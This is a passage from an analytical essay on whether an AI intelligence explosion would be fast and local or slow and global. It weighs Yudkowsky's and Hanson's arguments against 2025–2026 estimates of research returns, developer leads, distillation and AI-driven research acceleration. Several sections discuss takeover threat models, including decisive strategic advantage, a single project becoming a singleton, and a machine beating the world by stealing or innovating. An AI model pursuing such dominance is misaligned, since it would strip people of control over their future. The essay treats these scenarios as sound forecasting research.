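| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of the five ranges is entirely above 1. The lowest estimate is for chess, the field from which Yudkowsky took his clearest numbers in 2013. Forethought's first report on the subject, also from 2025, gave only a range of 1 to 4.

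Tadepalli's estimate of r is sensitive to the choice of data. He estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at the leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. The 2.5-fold figure combines four sources. The one he considered most relevant, based on the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, gives a 3.2-fold fall a year. With that source alone, r would be about 1.36.

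Estimates of growth in training efficiency differ even more. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate about 6-fold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is 1 for 3-fold growth, 1.6 for 6-fold growth and 2.1 for 10-fold growth.

More recent evidence suggests that the low figures may be too low. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. According to the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,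 Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

This matters because researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the growth in computing power does not explain, so overestimating that growth leads them to underestimate algorithmic progress. But Kaplan's statement is about the amount used in 2026, so it would raise estimates of r only if the outsiders' error had grown over the years.

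Chan and colleagues describe biases that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Computing power and software improved together, so some of the gains credited to software may have required the added computing power, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r too low. Counting authors can bias the estimate either way, because it's hard to decide who belongs to a field. Economists have tested the equation on industries that grow by a few percent a year, much slower than the growth it has to describe here.

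Chan and colleagues nevertheless calculated how fast an explosion might be. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results, assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, and found that progress would become ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But their average for λ is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles progress. Yudkowsky thought it would less than double progress, and Tadepalli's model does not allow a λ above 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

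### Tasks that people still have to do

These calculations assume that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, their part can delay the rest, a concern Häggström raised in his review of the 2013 book. Tadepalli built a model in which AI gradually takes over more of the tasks and an explosion depends on two conditions.

The first, familiar condition is that efficiency must rise fast enough for the same computers to run ever more automated researchers. The second is that the share of tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. If efficiency alone improves, the remaining human tasks eventually limit the rate of progress. If automation only extends to more tasks, a fixed number of automated researchers is spread over more work and cannot make up for ideas getting harder to find.

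He separated the two because the standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. It implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection to Hanson's growth model, that it included the number of minds but not how good they were.

To measure the second condition, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. This horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he got a return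 of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Anything above one is enough to meet the condition. This half of his calculation is the more speculative one, because it uses 96 test tasks to represent all of AI research.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warned that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest improvement led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

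This is fairly close to the last step of Yudkowsky's 2013 plan, which was to build a single model of many weighted curves. He had expected such a model to predict a foom, but this one's result falls almost exactly midway between an explosion and no explosion.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

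In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether more thinking can replace more computing, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, the two inputs were strong substitutes, so an AI with plenty of ideas could manage with the computers it had. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra thinking achieved almost nothing without extra computing. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, and could not tell which version was right.

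Even a moderate dependence on computing would limit how much additional researchers could speed up progress. If research output depends equally on thinking L and computing K, according to the formula [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), and ρ is −0.2, the first term disappears as L grows without limit and output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32, times K. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post on LessWrong, therefore gives a maximum speed-up of about 30-fold for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Thirty years of progress in one year would still be extraordinary, and nobody has measured ρ well. The ratio of researchers to computing power has already varied enormously without a shortage of either halting progress, which is evidence against a low ceiling. That evidence is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models.

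Better algorithms do not obviously remove the limit. They reduce the compute a small experiment needs, but they make the full training run more powerful by the same factor, so the gap between the two stays the same. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues considered the evidence mixed.

A related problem is that some algorithms help only on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A further has no effect until T increases. Cunningham and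 colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms of this kind only because they expected their computers to keep growing, and might have looked for others if computing power had been fixed.

Hanson may therefore be right that progress in algorithms depends on progress in hardware, a view he took from Grace's survey. Kaplan's statement is also consistent with this view. He credited algorithms with most of the recent gains, but he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers may have needed it to find those algorithms.

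Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. If nothing could shorten them, they would limit the pace of the doublings, just as the time needed to build factories limits the progress of Yudkowsky's fast chip engineers. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

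There was no self-improvement to measure in 2013, but by 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but adds that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people.

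Such figures measure activity, and much more code may bring only a little more progress. Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are not much better. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey and found the survey to be weak evidence, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help research for the feedback loop to sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimated that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If r is one, research effort must double over those points to produce the next doubling, which is roughly 15% more effort per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's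 staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, but even if that were true, the gain would be only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop could not yet sustain itself but was getting stronger.

Their threshold assumes that training efficiency triples each year. If it instead grows sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, r rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls to a little over 9%, almost exactly what the staff reported. The conclusion therefore depends on a number that specialists disagree about by more than a factor of two, and on a survey answer that is probably too high.

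METR later measured the progress itself. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the guess.

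Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from this report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. She added that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds".

Whether it compounds depends on r, which cannot be inferred from a single doubling of speed. Suppose AI takes over a company's research and immediately doubles the amount of research, but r is only 0.8. Progress becomes twice as fast at first, but each doubling of efficiency then takes 19% longer than the last, and after four doublings the company is back at its original pace. If a doubling took 4.5 months before the change, the boost lasts about a year. METR's comparison also covers about a year, so it is almost as consistent with a loop that is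 fading as with one that is accelerating. Computers and staff also grew over the same period, which makes it even harder to tell which is happening.

### From the whole field to one project

These estimates strengthen Yudkowsky's case in one respect. The best argument for his "fizzle" was that returns grow only as the logarithm of the work, so r would fall towards zero as research accumulated. None of the estimates is near zero. They are also higher than those for older industries such as farming and chip-making, where economists find that steady progress has required much more research effort over time.

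The estimates give less support to Yudkowsky's belief that the returns are far above what an explosion needs. In 2008 he thought a smooth, moderate rise unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. That strength corresponds to an r of one, and most of the central estimates are close to one. Hanson's expectation that feedback loops produce ordinary exponential growth is well within the estimated ranges. The estimates also come from research by people, on systems mostly below human level, so they are weak evidence about r far above that level. Even in Chan and colleagues' rather fast calculation, a tenfold acceleration takes 17 months. That is much longer than the "weeks or less" that Hanson attacked, though within the two years that Yudkowsky said his argument could accommodate.

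A higher r would not settle who controls the result, because the estimates are for whole fields. Ho and Whitfill counted everyone who published on a subject, and the efficiency gains in the data came from many companies and universities that used one another's ideas. If r is 1.9 for all of them, they may accelerate together, which is the global takeoff Hanson expected.

For a local explosion, one project must get such returns from its own work. If it does a tenth of the field's research and learns nothing from the rest, and λ is 1, its first doubling takes 45 months instead of the field's 4.5, whatever the value of r. It could avoid this delay only if its AI already did about as much research as everyone else combined, or if it could keep learning from its rivals while they learned little from it.

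## Whether improvements stay inside one project

Hanson expected very fast growth for the world as a whole, so he could accept a high r for the field and still deny that one small project would keep most of the gains. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky separately asked what makes one competitor pull away from the rest.

### Countries and chimpanzees

He began by asking why poorer countries often grow faster than richer ones. If knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the country that knows most should move further ahead every year. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had produced.

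Early humans pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. Yudkowsky speculated that better brains had made further improvements to the brain more valuable, which would have created a feedback loop. But the loop would not have given humans a lead if each improvement had spread to other primates. Viruses occasionally carry genes from one species to another, but he put the amount that passed between early humans and chimpanzees at about zero.

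Hanson had drawn the same contrast in 2008, so he and Yudkowsky agreed that how far a leader gets ahead depends on copying. In the exchange they later published as a book, Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect the size of the winner's lead. A lead grows when competitors have very unequal resources, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors use the same standards, or when they own shares in one another. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, including how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output helps it improve again. They disagreed about which factors would matter most for AI.

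### Two extreme scenarios

In 2013 Yudkowsky described two opposite extremes. He warned that their features need not occur together.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of designs | AIs differ so much that they can hardly exchange skills or code | AIs are similar enough to exchange skills, code and algorithms freely |
| Number of projects | Few leading ones | Very many |
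| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little of their research | Developers sell almost every innovation |
| Source of improvement | One project's unshared algorithm, then the AI's work on itself | The world economy of AIs, and published research |
| Size of leads | A late spike in ability turns a lead of days into an enormous one | Leads stay small, and those behind catch up cheaply |
| Unity | One AI spreads over more hardware and keeps a single set of goals | Large AIs split into parts with their own goals |
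| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

The two scenarios differ in secrecy because an AI gains most by sharing its improvements in the global one and by withholding them in the local one. In the global scenario, an AI that finds an improvement is like the novelist Stephen King, who earns far more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. In the local scenario, it is more like the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions.

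### Apples, standards and chess programs

The first row of the table goes back to an argument Yudkowsky made in December 2008. He asked readers to imagine two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple, and everything it later learns about apples depends on that concept, so the two in effect think in different languages. He thought that even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned, and that AIs with different designs would find it easier to relearn everything from raw data.

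Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade. An AI that could understand an improvement made for a different design and adapt it to its own would already be able to do AI research. Yudkowsky concluded that a takeoff would probably start before such trade became practical.

Hanson replied that almost every new technology first appears in many forms and then converges on one. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes were once serious alternatives. He granted that visionary AI researchers chose incompatible designs, but he expected commercial developers to try much harder to match one another's standards. He wrote that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements.

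In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that his analysis did not allow the shared scenario. By 2013 he had seen chess programs improve faster once programmers published their code and used one another's ideas. He wrote that this, together with Hanson's argument, had "shifted me significantly toward thinking that the ecological scenario is not completely unthinkable". "Ecological" was his word for a takeoff spread over many AIs. This was a real but limited concession, since he gave no probability and still expected the local scenario. His main reason was that he expected the returns on cognitive reinvestment to be large enough to outweigh the other conditions.

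### The five-second argument

Yudkowsky illustrated how large returns could do this with an example that he said was too extreme even for him to believe. Suppose a simple trick gives a project superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds after the project finds it. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, so the first project wins however many rivals it has and however similar their designs are. It also would not sell the trick, even if a rival would pay a billion dollars within one second, because it would gain more by keeping the trick secret for another four seconds and taking over everything.

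He allowed one possible exception, that very large minds might inevitably break up into quarrelling parts, but he doubted it because a human brain and an insect colony both hold together.

The argument works if the winner gets from discovery to dominance in five seconds, but it requires the winner to get there before anyone else makes the same discovery. Suppose there are five rivals, each of which would take six months on average to make the discovery independently and is equally likely to make it at any moment.

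| Time from discovery to dominance | Chance that at least one rival finds the trick in that time |
|---|---|
| Five seconds | 1 in 630,000 |
| One day | 3% |
| One week | 17% |
| One month | 57% |
| Six months | 99% |

These figures probably overstate the leader's advantage, because rivals who read the same papers and buy the same chips tend to make discoveries at about the same time. But a rival that makes a discovery late is still behind, so the result also depends on whether the leader's advantage then grows or shrinks.

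Yudkowsky expected the leading project's advantage to grow. In his local scenario, the nearest competitor is seven days behind, and a late spike in the leader's ability makes those seven days decisive. Whether a seven-day lead is decisive depends on how ability grows over time. If both projects grow exponentially at the same rate, with a doubling time of d days, the leader remains 2^(7/d) times as capable as its rival. This ratio is 1.18 if ability doubles every 30 days, 2 if it doubles every week, and 128 if it doubles every day.

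The ratio itself increases if growth accelerates towards a blow-up, as it does when r is above one. The simplest such curve is 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity at time C. Seventy days before C, the leader is only 1.1 times as capable as a rival seven days behind. It is twice as capable a week before C and eight times as capable one day before. Physical limits would stop the curve somewhere, so the leader gains a decisive lead only if the steep part lasts long enough.

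Both calculations assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival can copy a published method or steal the program, it can close most of the gap at any time before the leader acts.

The argument is therefore much weaker for a slower takeoff. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, research takes 17 months to become ten times as fast, and a rival four months behind would be well into its own acceleration by then. In 2008, Yudkowsky said that his case would survive a foom that took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". That may be true, but his argument would then depend on secrecy, and the five-second example was supposed to show that such conditions hardly matter.

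### How close the rivals are

By 2026 the best models from different developers were similar in capability. In May, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's best model at 159 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's at 157, Anthropic's at 156 and Meta's at 155. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped, so the order was unclear.

Another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows that a lead can be brief. When the firm introduced version 4.0 of the index, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 50, 49 and 48, according to the news site The Decoder. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other developer's best model. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported scores of 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company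 Moonshot AI. The number of developers with a model above 50 had risen from two to six since early June.

This supports Hanson's expectation that leads stay small. But six developers is closer to Yudkowsky's local scenario than to the "many, many" projects of the global one.

A better measure of how long an advantage lasts is the lag of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of them were on average three months behind the best closed models. By May 2026 its estimate was four months. The lag is longer on some other measures:

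- **Private tests:** *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of 8–10 months on those whose questions are not public, against 4–6 months on public ones.
- **Computer security:** Epoch AI put the lag at 6–7 months in October 2026. A British government institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

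These figures describe past progress. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was still nine points below Claude Fable 5. The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the same level. If closed models' progress is speeding up, the followers could take longer to gain the next nine points or fall further behind.

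A lead of several months over projects that rely on open-weight models is far longer than the seven days in Yudkowsky's scenario. The leader could complete a takeoff that lasted weeks before those projects caught up, but not one that lasted two years. The leading closed developers are only weeks apart by these scores, so one of them could finish before the others caught up only if takeoff were faster still. The evidence on leads favours Hanson only if he is also right that no single project can improve that quickly.

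Public scores also leave out models that developers have not released. Artificial Analysis described Claude Fable 5 as "the first public Mythos-class model", which implies that Anthropic already had a model in that class that was not public. An unreleased model can speed up its developer's research while rivals cannot study it. But rivals have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap in public scores.

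METR found that progress had sped up more at Anthropic than across all developers, which gives Yudkowsky some support on this point. But METR compared each group with its own past, so the finding does not show that Anthropic was improving faster than its nearest rival. A lasting difference in growth rates would still matter more than a lead of a few points.

### What rivals can copy

Designs have converged, as Hanson predicted. Almost all the leading language models are versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, along with its parameters and a description of the training method. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time.

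DeepSeek also used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, which made those models much better at reasoning. This technique, called *distillation*, gets around the barrier in Yudkowsky's apple example. He was right that AIs with different designs cannot simply exchange their internal concepts, and that relearning them from data is easier. But the data can be another AI's answers, and a model can acquire a good deal of a rival's skill from them.

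A developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation, without the rival's permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. Any company that sells access to a model therefore gives away part of its advantage, which is how Hanson expected innovations to spread. The company can prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but then it loses the income from selling access. Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps them overtake, since they can only learn from a model that already exists.

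Yudkowsky's local scenario fits AI companies' publication practices better than Hanson's view does. For many of the best closed models, Epoch AI lists the computing power used in training as unknown or gives only a speculative estimate. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing much of its best evidence.

Researchers still take secrets with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI and other rivals in 2025. Such moves make it hard to keep a general method secret for two years, but they are less of a threat to a project that needs secrecy for only a few weeks.

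Some developers also have a financial interest in their rivals. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic. Hanson recommended such arrangements in 2008 as a way to reduce conflict. He compared them to the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers and can buy control of a country that is attacking theirs instead of fighting it. A developer with a stake in the winner would lose less, but the winner's improvements could still stay inside one project.

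### Neither a basement nor the world economy

The leading projects are much larger than the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described at Jane Street. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. A single processor performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 16,000 years to do that many.

Such projects are still a tiny part of the world economy. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of world output. But the leading developers have a far larger share of the advanced chips and specialised researchers on which AI progress depends. Hanson's doubt that a small project could out-innovate the rest of the world has less force when a few large developers do much of the relevant research. The situation also differs from the one Yudkowsky imagined, because a small team with a few deep insights would now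 have to compete with these developers.

However, the leaders' larger training runs have not stopped others from following them. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a ninetieth of the figure for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index, 148.2 against 147.4, six months after Grok 4 came out. It came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had used about eleven times as much computing power. The estimates are rough, and part of the reduction in computing came from general progress that the leaders could use as well. Still, Moonshot's progress resembles China's growth more than the separation of humans from chimpanzees.

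### People outside a shared takeoff

Yudkowsky argued that a global takeoff could also leave people behind, because human neurons are slow and nobody can install a new algorithm in a brain. He compared humanity to a country that bars foreign investment and can stay poor indefinitely while others grow. Someone could slip into North Korea and open a shop, but it would be a bad investment for anyone who did not care about North Koreans. He added that AIs might learn to trust one another by inspecting each other's code, which they could not do with people. At the end of the Jane Street debate, he also said that even a takeoff across many projects would leave behind "the ones with the biological brains".

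The comparison leaves out ownership. People do not need faster brains to earn income from shares in a growing company, just as a country with outdated factories can earn money from investments abroad. In Yudkowsky's own summary of Hanson's scenario, existing people and companies share in the gains, although they become a shrinking part of the economy. Ownership protects them only as long as the AIs, or whoever controls the AIs, respect their property, and competition among many of them does not guarantee that they will.

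Yudkowsky thought the global scenario had one advantage for people, in that partial success would be worth something. If all AIs had equal shares and one in a million cared about human values, people could benefit from a millionth of the universe, which he considered "quite a lot". In a local takeoff, everything would depend on the winner's goals. He also suggested that policy might decide which scenario occurred, because a well-intentioned project with enough money, computing power and good researchers might become a singleton even if a global takeoff was otherwise the likely result. Such a project would need a much more durable lead than any developer's public models had in 2026.

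## Hanson's 2014 review of Superintelligence

In 2014 the idea of one project outpacing all its rivals reached a much wider public. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how fast a machine of roughly human intelligence might improve, and whether the project that built it could then control the world. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Hanson read it that July, along with a few dozen reviews, and complained that only two of the reviews, both on Goodreads, mentioned his main objection. He explained the objection in a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom" and asked readers what he was missing.

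Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a version of Hanson's history of growth, in which another jump would make the world economy double about every two weeks. But he gave this pattern little weight and promised "stronger reasons for taking heed", which he looked for, as Yudkowsky had, in the process of improving a machine.

### Bostrom's model of a takeoff

Bostrom summed up that process in an equation:

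rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, and it can fall as well as rise. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the corners and edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. Bostrom acknowledged that the equation is only qualitative until someone decides how to measure its terms.

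Bostrom expected effort to increase once a machine reached human level, because success would attract money and researchers. At the *crossover*, the machine's own work begins to contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's. If its effort is then proportional to its intelligence I, dI/dt = cI/R, where c is a constant and R is recalcitrance. If R stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) later argued that such a blow-up is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and stressed the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which has no separate term in Bostrom's equation.

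Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Programmers might find one crucial insight only after everything else was ready. A machine might also combine specialised methods with a general reasoner and use whichever works better. If the specialised methods score 100, and the general reasoner starts at 25 and doubles every month, the machine seems to make no progress for two months, and then its score doubles every month. He also borrowed Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on a scale that includes all possible minds.

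Even if better algorithms were hard to find, a project could buy more computers or give the machine more knowledge. Bostrom imagined a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed, so that within weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress.

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likelier than a slow one, though he admitted that neither had any precedent "outside myth and religion". The duration matters because a project that finishes its takeoff before any rival starts could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough of a lead to dominate the world, and become a singleton. Hanson understood Bostrom to expect gaps between projects similar to the years or decades that separated different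 countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets.

### The argument from modules

Hanson defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He expected machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all of them, but he doubted that a local explosion could happen within weeks.

His reason was that minds and programs do each task by combining many modules, or specialised parts. Evolution has filled the human brain with good ones, and programmers have slowly built up libraries of them over seventy years. Writing better software is also a mental task that needs many modules. Much of the work is making new modules that resemble old ones but function in slightly different contexts, because software tends to fail outside its original context.

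Hanson estimated that a machine able to do a wide range of tasks well would need thousands of good modules. A machine that was much better at innovating across that range would need much better versions of all of them. He thought this was far too much for a project the size of those that made nuclear weapons or rockets. He also didn't think the project could avoid this work by specialising in the theory of intelligence, because he doubted that there was much useful theory left to find. He thought it would have to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

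The rest of the world would be innovating in the meantime. Other teams would sell their improvements, spend the income on further research and build on one another's work. Better software may make it easier to write more software, but if it helps everyone about equally, nobody gains a lead. A project that keeps its discoveries secret stops others from using them but loses the income from selling them.

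Hanson compared the idea of a single superintelligent machine to how someone in the year 1000 might have imagined "industry" if told that it was coming and involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square while everyone bowed down. But industry needed thousands of inventions and operates in thousands of places. The analogy illustrates Hanson's view well, but supports it only if intelligence is more like industry than like a single invention.

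A commenter on the review replied that one new idea can sometimes reorganise existing resources. Ignaz Semmelweis reduced hospital deaths by getting doctors to wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean transformed trade by making the container, rather than its contents, the unit of transport. These examples count against Hanson's view that progress comes mostly from small improvements. But other hospitals and shipping companies could copy both ideas, so the examples do not show that the inventor keeps the gains.

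### Ten doublings in four weeks

An example with assumed numbers shows how much growth Hanson was asking Bostrom to explain. A project with a thousandth of the world's capacity would need about ten doublings to match today's world, because 2^10 is 1,024. To do this in four weeks, it would have to double every 2.8 days. Hanson gave 15 years as the doubling time of the world economy, so the project would have to grow almost 2,000 times as fast. The table gives the required doubling times for other starting shares.

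| Starting share of world capacity | Doublings needed | Doubling time if the project takes four weeks | Doubling time if it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 2.1 days | 27 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.8 days | 37 days |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 days | 55 days |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 8.4 days | 110 days |

The comparison with 15 years may exaggerate the difficulty, because AI could speed up the rest of the world as well. If the world economy doubled every two weeks, it would double twice during those four weeks. A project that started with a thousandth of the world's capacity would need twelve doublings to catch up, or one every 2.3 days, which is only six times the world's rate. But its size relative to the rest of the world would still have to rise about 1,000-fold, or 28% a day for four weeks. The strongest point in Hanson's review is that a project's share never changes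 if the project and the world grow at the same rate, however high.

Katja Grace led an online reading group on the book. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), readers discussed how much a project would have to grow to take over the world. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A reader thought this was too high, since controlling a small part of the economy, such as the armed forces, might be enough, and the machine could also steal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a team 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He added that stealing helps only if the machine is better at it than everyone else, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets.

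Hanson did not discuss theft in the review, but he did so two years later in *The Age of Em*. In the passage that Muehlhauser quoted, the machine has to beat the rest of the world at some combination of stealing and innovating. Hanson thought the whole story resembled a comic-book super-villain plot.

Joshua Fox, another member of the reading group, gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Other readers replied that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards, and Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that an AI could find human allies too. The conquests show that a small force can win without matching its opponents' total resources. However, the Spaniards brought ships and weapons that many generations in Europe and Asia had developed, so their success does not explain how a small project could create such an advantage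 by itself.

### Does intelligence have a general core?

Hanson's argument depends on his claim that intelligence has "no one place to improve it". If one general learning method can produce most of the modules, a project that improves the method improves thousands of them at once. Hanson considered this unlikely because he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference in his nine years as an AI researcher. But those years had ended two decades earlier, and nobody at the time had built anything close to human-level AI, so his experience is weak evidence about methods that researchers had not yet discovered.

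He also offered a new explanation for why people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. If most tasks use many of the same modules, this would happen even if the quality of each module varied independently. Suppose the brain has 1,000 equally important modules, each task uses a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of their qualities. Any two tasks share about half their modules, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. People would then seem to have a general ability even though none exists. Because scores would be correlated with or without a general core, the correlation is poor evidence for one, and it is not evidence against one.

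Hanson gave his "main reason" for doubting foom in a follow-up post that summer, *Irreducible Detail*. He argued that general theories in several fields imply that no general theory will ever easily predict the details. Thermodynamics implies that learning the exact state of a physical system takes a lot of resources. In finance, a cheap way to predict the prices of particular assets would be so valuable that few people can have one. In cryptography, no general method breaks every well-designed code. He expected intelligence to be similar. If its value comes mostly from accumulating many expensive parts, there may be no powerful theory that would give the first project to discover it an overwhelming lead.

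A reader replied that Hanson had mixed two kinds of example. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit, but markets and codes are hard to beat because other people adapt, so the difficulty depends on the opponents. Investors find it hard to beat rivals who are about as good as they are, but a much better investor might still succeed.

A more basic problem is that a simple method can learn a great deal of detail. Programmers do not have to discover every regularity in language themselves if their program can find them in text. Hanson may be right that a capable mind needs a great deal of detail, but that does not mean the mind must acquire it slowly.

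Bostrom's example of a machine that reads the Library of Congress therefore directly challenges the modules argument. Hanson did not discuss it. He wrote that all software shares the advantages Bostrom listed for digital minds. However, only a program that understands what it reads can use its speed to learn what is in a library, and the first project to build such a program would be the only project to have one for a while.

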